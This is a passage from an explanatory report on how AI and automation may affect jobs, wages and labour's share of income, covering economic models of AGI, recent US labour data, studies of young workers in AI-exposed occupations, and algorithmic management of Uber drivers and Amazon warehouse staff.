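But status can't be the whole explanation. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where few people had paid work. Some received a simple job, others the same money without working, and a third group neither. The job improved wellbeing substantially more than the money did, and 66 per cent of those with jobs were willing to continue for a while without pay. Having no job was normal in the camps, so the workers were probably gaining activity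 or purpose, not just escaping shame. But refugees have unusually little else to do, and people with money, friends and freedom to travel might find purpose elsewhere.

Retirement is an imperfect model for a world without work, because pensioners can look back on decades of employment and others often think they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old whose work had never been needed would have neither advantage.

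Governments could respond by paying people only if they worked, even at jobs that machines could do better. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs finding that this makes sense only if work benefits people in ways they don't take into account when deciding whether to work. People in Marienthal read less when they had more time and the library's books were free, which suggests that such benefits exist. But clubs, study, sport or caring for others might provide the same benefits without making anyone's income depend on a job.

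## Whether human work keeps a price once machines can do all of it

Even if machines could do every job better than people, employers might still pay people to work. Machines need chips and electricity, and as long as these are scarce, a person who does a task frees some for other uses. Economists who have studied this case mostly agree that people could still find paid work, but disagree about whether it would pay enough to live on.

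### Comparative advantage

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century. It depends on what each party gives up to do a task. Suppose a firm has one machine and can also hire a person:

| In one hour | Contracts drafted | or calls handled | Contracts given up per call |
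|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose a machine is better than a person at both handling calls and drafting contracts. If the person handles calls for an hour, the machine has an extra half hour, in which it can draft five contracts. If each contract sells for $4, the firm gains by hiring the person at any wage below $20 an hour.

That limit depends on how scarce machines are. An hour of machine time is worth $40 in this example only because it produces ten contracts at $4 each. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once using leading models. It also reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the price of a machine hour fell that much, from $40 to about $3, nobody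 would pay the person more than about $1.50 an hour. The person would still have a comparative advantage in calls and could get the job by accepting that wage.

Barnett (2025) makes the same point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, in response to people who find comparative advantage reassuring. The principle implies that both sides gain from trade, but not that either earns enough to live on.

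However, a wage of $1.50 an hour wouldn't necessarily make the person poor. If contracts also became thirteen times cheaper, an hour's wage would still buy five of them. He would be poorer only if other things he needs, such as food and housing, didn't become cheaper too. The effect on living standards therefore depends heavily on what stays scarce once machines are abundant.

### Why wages would follow the cost of compute

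Restrepo's forecast that labour's share of income will fall towards zero comes from a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute. He assumes that compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing. His starting point is a formula for how much of any task gets done:

*work done = human labour + compute ÷ compute needed to replace one unit of labour*

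If replacing one worker takes 10 units of compute, then 1,000 workers and 50,000 units of compute together do the work of 6,000 people. This calculation assumes that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, though some jobs may need so much that automating them would be very expensive.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and, he suspects, academic economics.

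If people did all the farming and machines did everything else, the supply of farm workers would stay fixed while other output kept growing. Food would become relatively scarcer and its price would keep rising. At some point, using compute to grow food would be cheaper than relying only on people. The same reasoning applies to all work whose shortage would hold back growth, so AI eventually does at least part of all such work. A shortage of potters wouldn't hold back growth, so pottery might remain entirely human work.

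When a small country trades with a very large one, the large country may have to produce both goods, because the small one can't supply enough of either. Humanity would be the small country in trade with AI, so people and AI wouldn't simply divide the essential work between them, as a quick reading of Ricardo might suggest.

Automating the bottlenecks also changes how machines affect the value of labour. Today, a second lorry is of little use to a firm without a second driver, so more lorries make drivers more valuable. Once AI can drive, a driver only saves the compute that would have replaced her. If all work is bottleneck work, the result is:

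*output = output per unit of compute × (compute + workers × compute that each worker saves)*

A worker's wage is then the value of the compute she saves. Suppose there are 100 million workers, each saves 10 units, and a unit of compute produces $5,000 of output a year:

| Compute | Yearly output | Wage per worker | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion units | $10 trillion | $50,000 | 50% | 25% |
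| 10 billion units | $55 trillion | $50,000 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 100 billion units | $505 trillion | $50,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Workers' pay doesn't fall, but they lose nearly all the leverage they had from being able to strike. Supplementary work doesn't solve this, since an employer would automate it if the wage exceeded the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. A potter, for example, might keep her job for life without sharing in the economy's growth.

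The constant wage depends on technology not changing. If better software halved the compute needed for every task, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and each worker would save half as much compute, so wages wouldn't change. If the improvement affected only the task a worker does best, her wage would probably fall. Restrepo also considers AI that makes all compute more productive by doing scientific research. His formula implies that wages would then rise too, although labour's share would still fall towards zero.

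To gauge roughly how far compute could outgrow human labour, he puts the capacity of all computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which makes the computers equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On this measure, people would still be the larger resource for a long time. But Epoch AI's estimate of tens of millions of agents suggests that software may need far less computing than a brain to do useful work. Those agents can't yet do everything a worker does, so we can't tell from either estimate when compute would overtake labour.

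### Better off compared with what

Restrepo also finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could raise total output by setting up a zone without AI and producing things the old way, because they would produce more there than they added to the AGI economy. But he assumes that the economy already uses its workers as productively as possible, so no such gain is possible.

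The argument is valid, but the comparison is with an economy that has no compute, not with today's. Today's workers already benefit from machines that do some tasks and make the remaining ones more valuable. They could lose this benefit and still earn more than workers in an economy without compute.

The zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his conclusion about wages then no longer follows. He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of such resources, and that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, leaving workers who own no land worse off.

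An average can also hide large losses. If a shortage of compute holds back automation, he expects wages to change gradually. If the obstacle is that nobody knows how to automate a task, a breakthrough could cut some people's pay overnight. A translator might earn $100,000 because AI cannot yet do one part of her job. If AI learned to do that part for $30,000 worth of compute, her wage would fall to $30,000, because she would have no better task to move to.

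In *Discussion*, a published reply to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured", partly because the step that matters now is from partial to full automation. They also question the assumption that doubling labour and compute doubles output, because minerals might run short. People's wants change as they get richer, and they may shift their spending towards things like health care and education. Some people value work for its own sake, so automating it could take away something they want.

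They also partly strengthen his case. Some work, such as professional sport, may always need people, but the economy could grow without limit as long as AI could do enough of the other work. Labour's share could therefore collapse before AI could do everything.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) look more closely at wages as automation advances. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them and assume that machines take over steadily harder ones. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation pushes wages up by raising productivity and pushes them down by displacing workers into fewer tasks.

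The outcome depends on how much capital there is. In the model, one unit of capital can do as much as one worker in any automated task. Labour stays scarcer than capital only if capital per worker is greater than:

*share of tasks that machines can do ÷ share that only people can do*

For wages to stay above what a unit of capital earns, the economy needs more than 4 units of capital per worker when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, more than 19 at 95 per cent, and more than 99 at 99 per cent. With less capital, some people have to compete with machines at tasks machines can do, and everyone's wage falls to that level. The fall can be sudden. In one example with 10 units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent.

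Korinek and Suh simulate four futures in which people save and build up capital over time:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising as output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
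| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the hardest ones slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. In the two AGI scenarios, the starting values imply that wages fall by nearly two-thirds and stay there, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year.

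This result is compatible with Restrepo's finding that workers gain. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation equal what they would be with no automation. They are much lower than today's because today's workers benefit from partial automation. The comparison with today is more useful for someone who earns a wage now.

The fourth scenario shows that a collapse needn't be permanent. If some tasks remain beyond the reach of machines, workers can become scarce again once enough capital has built up. Society could also choose to keep some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but the loss of output would grow.

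### Scarce capital and scarce land

The shortage of minerals that worried the discussants makes the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource that earns a tenth of all income, wages in the business-as-usual case peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. This happens even though machines in that case never become able to do every task.

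Barnett builds his argument on such shortages. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers, so wages depend on whether everything else that workers need increases as well. For example, suppose labour earns 60 per cent of income, physical capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent. With his standard production formula and no change in technology, wages would change as follows:

| What becomes 1,000 times as plentiful | New wage as a share of the old one |
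|---|---|
| Workers, including AGI | 6% |
| Workers and physical capital | 50% |
| Workers, physical capital and land | 100% |

With these numbers, a shortage of factories and railways hurts wages far more than a shortage of land. Barnett thinks a shortage of factories and railways is plausible because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. But the shortage could be temporary, since AGI could help build factories and speed up research. He expects better technology to support wages for many years.

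He is more pessimistic about the long run because the supply of land is fixed and technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AGI workers would compete for the same land and energy. Land might earn more from computers than from farming, and the price of food could rise above what a person can earn.

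In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, they eventually recovered because people died and labour became scarcer. If machines could do the same work, wages would lose this lower limit, since machines might cost less to run than a person costs to feed. Tractors replaced horses, in Leontief's example, for much the same reason.

Barnett guesses that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal judgements rather than results from the model, and they already allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people. The 20-year figure is harder to defend than the argument about the distant future, because it depends on AGI arriving soon and on capital falling far behind.

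He distinguishes wages from welfare, since people could live on investments, state support or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *Life after work*, arguing that full automation would probably make most people much better off even if wages collapsed. They published this on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

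### Weak links

All these forecasts of falling wages require machines to take over nearly all tasks, or to do so faster than capital can keep up. The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks this could take a long time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes production as a chain of tasks in which one failure can ruin the whole. His best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made its rubber seals brittle. The scarce tasks in such a chain earn high returns, so people who do them can become more valuable as machines improve at the rest.

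Computers have already provided a partial test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an observation that an ordinary desktop has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines could do unlimited amounts of some tasks but none of the others changed:

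*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Here *s* is the share of GDP that currently goes to those tasks, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They mostly use 0.3 for *σ*, which assumes that this is hard to do. Unlimited software would then raise output by less than 1 per cent. If machines took over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth. But output would more than triple in that second case if *σ* were 0.75, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure for an economy with such powerful machines.

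The same logic can explain what happens to individual jobs. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones thinks automating 75 per cent of a job's tasks can raise pay, while automating all of them lowers it, and he gives Uber drivers as an example of full automation lowering pay.

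Labour's share of income could depend heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, it eventually rises to 100 per cent if people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, and falls to zero if machines can do everything. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, labour's share stays at a little over 60 per cent.

These three futures separate sooner if machines improve faster. If automation continues at its historical pace across the economy, they look the same for about 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend. If the whole economy changes as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. With full automation at that pace, income becomes infinite before 2060, so in practice some limit outside the model would have to stop the growth.

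These dates are much less reliable than the general point about weak links. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, and they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's yearly improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. In a critical blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. Firms may also redesign work to avoid a weak link. For example, a shop whose customers pay by phone doesn't need a robot that can count out change.

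Cost could delay automation even where machines can do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people would stay cheaper for decades in many of these jobs, even if the machines' cost halved every year. Epoch AI has since measured much faster price falls, but in mathematics, science and games rather than in work that needs cameras and equipment on site.

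### The assumptions that decide the result

If machines can do everything, the main models of Restrepo, Korinek and Suh, and Jones and Tonetti all have labour's share of income falling towards zero as machines multiply. None of them implies that wages themselves fall to zero. Whether a wage remains enough to live on depends on several further assumptions:

| Question | Better for wages | Worse for wages |
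|---|---|---|
| Do any essential tasks always need people? | Yes, even a small share | No, machines can do them all |
| Does capital keep up with automation? | Capital builds up faster, so labour stays scarce | Automation spreads faster and crowds people into the remaining tasks |
| Do land, energy and materials stay scarce? | Machines help make them cheaper | Machines compete with people for a fixed supply |
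| Does technology keep improving? | Research keeps raising what each worker can produce | Progress slows while the number of machines keeps growing |

Another assumption of the models is that workers receive the full value of what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this would last if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power. Owners who could write the rules might pay people less than the value of the compute their work saves, and those people would have little leverage to stop it.

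## What jobs, wages and labour's share of income show so far

In the models of full automation, wages collapse only after machines have taken over most tasks. Nothing like that has happened yet. The US unemployment rate was 4.2 per cent in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), relaying a Fortune report. Hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation over the year to the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

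Two measures have moved the way pessimists expect, though. Workers' share of American income is at a record low, and employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about the causes of both.

### Harari's 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate, which Harari relied on, covered 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest. The model used nine features of each occupation, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it required. They called an occupation high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70 per cent, and such occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers.

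The figure is therefore an estimate of how many people did work that machines might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne didn't try to predict how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, laws and the cost of the machines. Harari turned their estimates for telemarketers and insurance underwriters into a 99 per cent probability that both would lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. He also gave a probability of 96 per cent for chefs, but that was Frey and Osborne's figure for restaurant cooks. Their figure for chefs and head cooks was 10 per cent.

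Halfway through the 20 years, some occupations near the top of the list had grown and others had shrunk. The last column gives rounded changes based on the federal government's yearly survey of occupations.

| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation | US employment, 2013 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | Down by more than half |
| Cashiers | 97% | Almost unchanged |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | Up by about a third |
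| Paralegals | 94% | Up by more than a quarter |

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated Frey and Osborne's calculation using a survey that asked workers what they did in their jobs. People with the same job title did different things, and most had some tasks that were hard to automate, such as advising customers. The estimated share of US jobs at high risk of automation fell to 9 per cent. A 2018 OECD study of 32 countries put the share at 14 per cent, with another 32 per cent of jobs likely to change a lot. Both studies built on Frey and Osborne's judgements of what machines could do, so the lower estimates come from looking at tasks instead of job titles, not from doubts about the technology.

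All three estimates predate chatbots, and the ranking of occupations is out of date. Frey and Osborne gave construction labourers an 88 per cent chance of automation and software application developers about 4 per cent. Researchers now rank occupations by AI exposure, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses a ranking with software developers at the top and construction labourers at the bottom.

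### A record low that keeps moving

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put labour's share of business output at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The share falls when real hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour. Over the previous year, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent and output per hour by 2.1 per cent. If consumer prices and companies' output prices rose equally fast, that difference would lower a share of 53.6 per cent to 53.0.

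Small quarterly changes mean little because the Bureau keeps revising the figures. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* put the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1 per cent. Three months later, Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) gave 53.7 per cent for the same quarter and 52.9 per cent for the second. The Bureau must since have raised the second-quarter figure to at least 53.0 per cent, or the third quarter wouldn't be a record low.

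The long decline is much larger than these revisions. Labour's share of income was about 63 per cent in 2000 and had fallen below 58 per cent by the early 2010s. It has averaged about 55.6 per cent this decade, according to UA.News. Most of the fall therefore came before ChatGPT was released.

*Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, uses a different measure. It cites a Wall Street Journal calculation that wages and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all US income in the third quarter, down from about 58 per cent in 1970. This measure is lower partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, and partly because it divides by the income of the whole economy, which includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

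Economists dispute how much of the decline is real. Three problems matter most:

- **Self-employment.** A plumber who owns her business earns some of her income from working and some from her van and tools, and statisticians have to guess the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the decline up to then came from the method of guessing.
- **Software and research.** Statisticians used to treat these as running costs and now count them as investment, which adds to the measured income of capital. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this change accounts for the long-run decline.
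- **Wear and tear.** The usual labour share counts money spent replacing worn-out equipment as income for owners.

The last problem could grow with AI, because its chips need replacing much sooner than buildings do. Suppose a company produces 100 a year, pays 55 in wages and needs 15 to replace worn-out equipment. Workers get 55 per cent of output, which is the usual measure of labour's share, but 65 per cent of what is left after replacing the equipment. If output rose to 106 and the extra 6 all went on replacing equipment, the usual measure would fall to 52 per cent, although neither workers nor owners had gained or lost anything.

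The part of the decline that is real has several possible causes. Daily Sabah lists weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad, with automation as a more recent influence. Common Dreams adds corporate consolidation and weaker legal protection, and quotes Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think-tank, who says workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. These explanations overlap, since a union has less power when the factory can move abroad or install robots. Generative AI can't be the main cause of a decline that started around 2000, but the decline shows that a lot of income can shift from workers to owners while nearly all workers stay employed.

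### Lower demand for labour without replacing anyone

In October 2026, the economist Paul Krugman argued that AI could hold down wages even if it never does anybody's job. In his account, companies are spending so much on AI that they are crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy, especially housing and manufacturing. Data centres cost a great deal and employ very few people, so when money goes into a data centre instead of a factory or a warehouse, total demand for labour is lower than it would have been.

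Suppose the same sum could pay for factories with 20,000 workers or data centres with 2,000. If the money goes to data centres, 18,000 people have to look for work elsewhere. Most will probably find it, but only because employers can hire them for somewhat less than the factories would have paid. This is why Krugman expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but not mass unemployment. He thinks the labour share will now decline faster than before.

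His argument requires the two kinds of investment to compete for the same savings, electricity or builders. A technology company would crowd out less other investment if it paid for a data centre with money from abroad or with profits it would otherwise have left in the bank. The effect would also weaken if the investment boom ended, whereas a machine that can do someone's job would still be able to do it. Slow wage growth during the boom is therefore poor evidence that people's skills are losing value.

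### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI has begun to affect employment. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of American firms. The study divides occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

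Across all ages, employment grew by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group, so the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the others. That gap was up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

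Firms hired fewer young workers but didn't dismiss them more often. Drago and Laine expected automation to begin this way. Base pay hardly changed, though the records don't include bonuses or shares.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, publishes data on whether users hand Claude a whole task or work through it together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell by about 10 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in handing over whole tasks. Working through tasks together had no clear effect on young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Anthropic defined these categories, and Claude sorted the conversations into them.

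There are good reasons for caution, most of which the researchers give themselves:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and anything that hurt graduates would look like an effect of AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the difference between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percentage points. But this may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
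- Exposed occupations were already on a different path. They did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. By November 2022 they were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019, however, and they kept falling for more than three years.
- The gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 percentage points there, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13 in the payroll records.

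The national survey and the payroll records show almost the same gap in professional, information and financial services, 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. A change in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey answers explains part of this difference. The fall in office work therefore looks real, but the 19 per cent figure is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

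### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler think many studies have blamed AI for the effects of working from home. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone is at home. A firm that goes remote may therefore prefer people who already know the job.

The two causes are difficult to separate because they mostly affect the same occupations. A financial analyst can work from home and hand much of her work to a chatbot, whereas a carpenter can do neither. The rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

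Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested AI and remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations in an occupation's exposure to either one predicted that the junior share of new hires would be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often undetectable. Firms and regions that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors later.

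The timing also supports them. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in forklightning, the economist David Deming points to their finding that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out. AI can't have caused that part of the fall, though it could have contributed later. The timing doesn't fit remote work neatly either, since remote work spread suddenly in 2020 and the gap in the payroll records was still widening in 2026, but firms may have taken years to change whom they hired.

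The best test would use occupations that score high for AI exposure and low for remote work, or the reverse. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks, for example, are fairly exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations that can't be done remotely, young workers still fared worse in the ones more exposed to AI. AI exposure also still predicted a fall in junior hiring when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as payroll records allowed. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and judged who was junior from their position and work history, while the payroll study used age.

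Several other analyses attribute young workers' difficulties to remote work or generally weak hiring. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Federal Reserve analysis that linked young graduates' unemployment to jobs that people can do remotely and found that AI didn't explain it. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports a study by the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work but found no consistent harm from AI.

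The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) offers two more arguments: 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly, and unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. The second suggests a wider cause, since those without degrees are less likely to work in exposed occupations. The first is weaker, because an occupation can grow while its employers hire fewer beginners, which is roughly what the payroll records show.

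Recent graduates aren't facing a job market collapse. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) puts their unemployment rate at a little over 5 per cent, though the gap between them and older graduates seems to be widening.

Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. A manager who has divided a job into written instructions and files for a remote worker has done much of the preparation for giving it to software. Some research has found that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI.

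### How the findings fit together

Two other well-known studies found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers, the same ones who reported saving about 3 per cent of their time with chatbots, to official records of pay and hours. According to Lambert and Schindler, the study found little effect on either in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks changes in the mix of occupations Americans work in. In 2025 it reported that this mix had changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread.

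| Study | What it compares | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed US occupations, to June 2026 | A 19% gap | Other causes, and firms outside the sample |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior and senior hires in four countries, to 2025 | Remote work explains more than AI | Job losses that hit juniors and seniors equally |
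| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces with and without chatbots, to 2024 | Little effect on pay or hours | The effects of later, more capable AI |
| Yale Budget Lab | The mix of occupations across the US workforce | No unusual disruption | Fewer beginners within an occupation |

All four can be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 per cent fall in employment among those exposed young workers is at most 0.6 per cent of all jobs, spread over three and a half years. A change of that size is easy to miss in a national total. A Danish accountant can also keep her salary and hours while her firm decides not to replace a trainee who left.

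Freelance work may show effects earlier, because clients can stop buying it at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. It also cites research that found a 24 per cent rise in demand for machine-learning programmers. The fall in writers' earnings was modest and occurred in a small market.

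### How many firms use AI

AI can't have displaced many people at firms that don't use it. In September 2023 only 3.7 per cent of American firms told a Census Bureau survey that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The think-tank takes this as evidence that AI did not cause graduates' early difficulties, which began years before the survey.

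By 2026 the survey's figure was several times higher. Some of the increase comes from new wording, because the Census Bureau had broadened its question to cover AI in any part of the business. The survey also counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so it is a poor guide to how many workers AI affects.

AI companies report much heavier use in their own offices. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. In April 2025 its chief executive said that well over 30 per cent of its code involved engineers accepting AI's suggestions. Google reported these figures itself, and it sells the tools in question. The figures also measure only lines of code. Software engineers spend much of the day deciding what to build and finding out why it doesn't work, so a company could let AI write most of its code and still need all its engineers.

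### What a loss of economic worth would look like

If people were losing their economic worth, several things should happen, probably in roughly this order:

| Sign | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Firms hire fewer beginners for work that AI can do | Present in the United States, but the cause is disputed |
| Firms lay off experienced workers in the same occupations | Not visible in the payroll records |
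| Pay falls for the exposed work | Little change in base pay, but lower earnings for some freelance writers |
| People who lose such work can't find any other | No clear sign, though hiring is weak |
| Output grows quickly with hardly any extra labour | Partly present |
| Pay falls for most workers | Absent |

Layoffs in the United States stayed at about 1.6 million in September 2026, while firms hired 5.4 million people. Weak job growth is harder to interpret because it can result from fewer people looking for work, even when employers' demand for workers hasn't fallen. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, but UA.News also reports an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has dropped by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025.

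Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. The increase is far smaller than the models of rapid automation imply, and it began before firms had generative AI.

Steady pay doesn't rule out a later fall in wages or a drop in hiring now. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so the years before a collapse could look much like 2026. Average pay also excludes people who aren't hired. If a firm that used to hire ten trainees at $50,000 each now hires four at the same salary, its average starting salary is still $50,000, because the six it no longer hires aren't counted.

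## How far software now directs people at work

Algorithmic management has taken over more of the decisions in a working day for drivers, couriers and warehouse workers than for most other people, because a phone or scanner can record almost everything they do. Employment and pay figures don't record who makes these decisions.

### One shift

Consider a woman who drives for Uber in London. She logs in at seven in the morning and waits. The app then offers her a trip at a stated price, with a few seconds to accept. Until she logs off, software makes or shapes most of the decisions about her work:

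| Decision | What the software does | What she can see | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Offers her a trip | The offer, but not why she got it | Decline it |
| Pay | Sets her fee and the passenger's fare separately | Her fee, and Uber's average cut for the week | Decline the trip |
| Route | Suggests a route and records the one she takes | The suggested route | Take another road, at the risk of a fraud alert |
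| Pace | Determines how long she waits between trips | How long she has waited so far | Move to another area or log off |
| Rating | Averages passengers' scores | Her average | Very little |
| Suspension | Flags suspected fraud and can block her account | A message | Ask Uber for a review |
| Dismissal | Flags low ratings, though Uber says a person decides | The outcome | Appeal, then go to court |

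Drivers can decline a trip, but the fear of getting fewer offers afterwards can weaken that right. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues held a workshop with 15 British drivers. One said that when offers stop after a couple of refusals, a driver starts to wonder whether the system is ignoring him, and accepts the next trip whether it suits him or not. Drivers can't find out whether the system penalises refusals, so the suspicion alone can make them accept badly paid work.

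In a typical Amazon warehouse, a screen or scanner shows a worker which item to handle next and records the time between scans. France's data protection authority found in 2023 that one Amazon subsidiary logged scans less than 1.25 seconds apart as possible errors and pauses of ten minutes or more as idle time. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. One Baltimore site had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

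### How common it is

The best international figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

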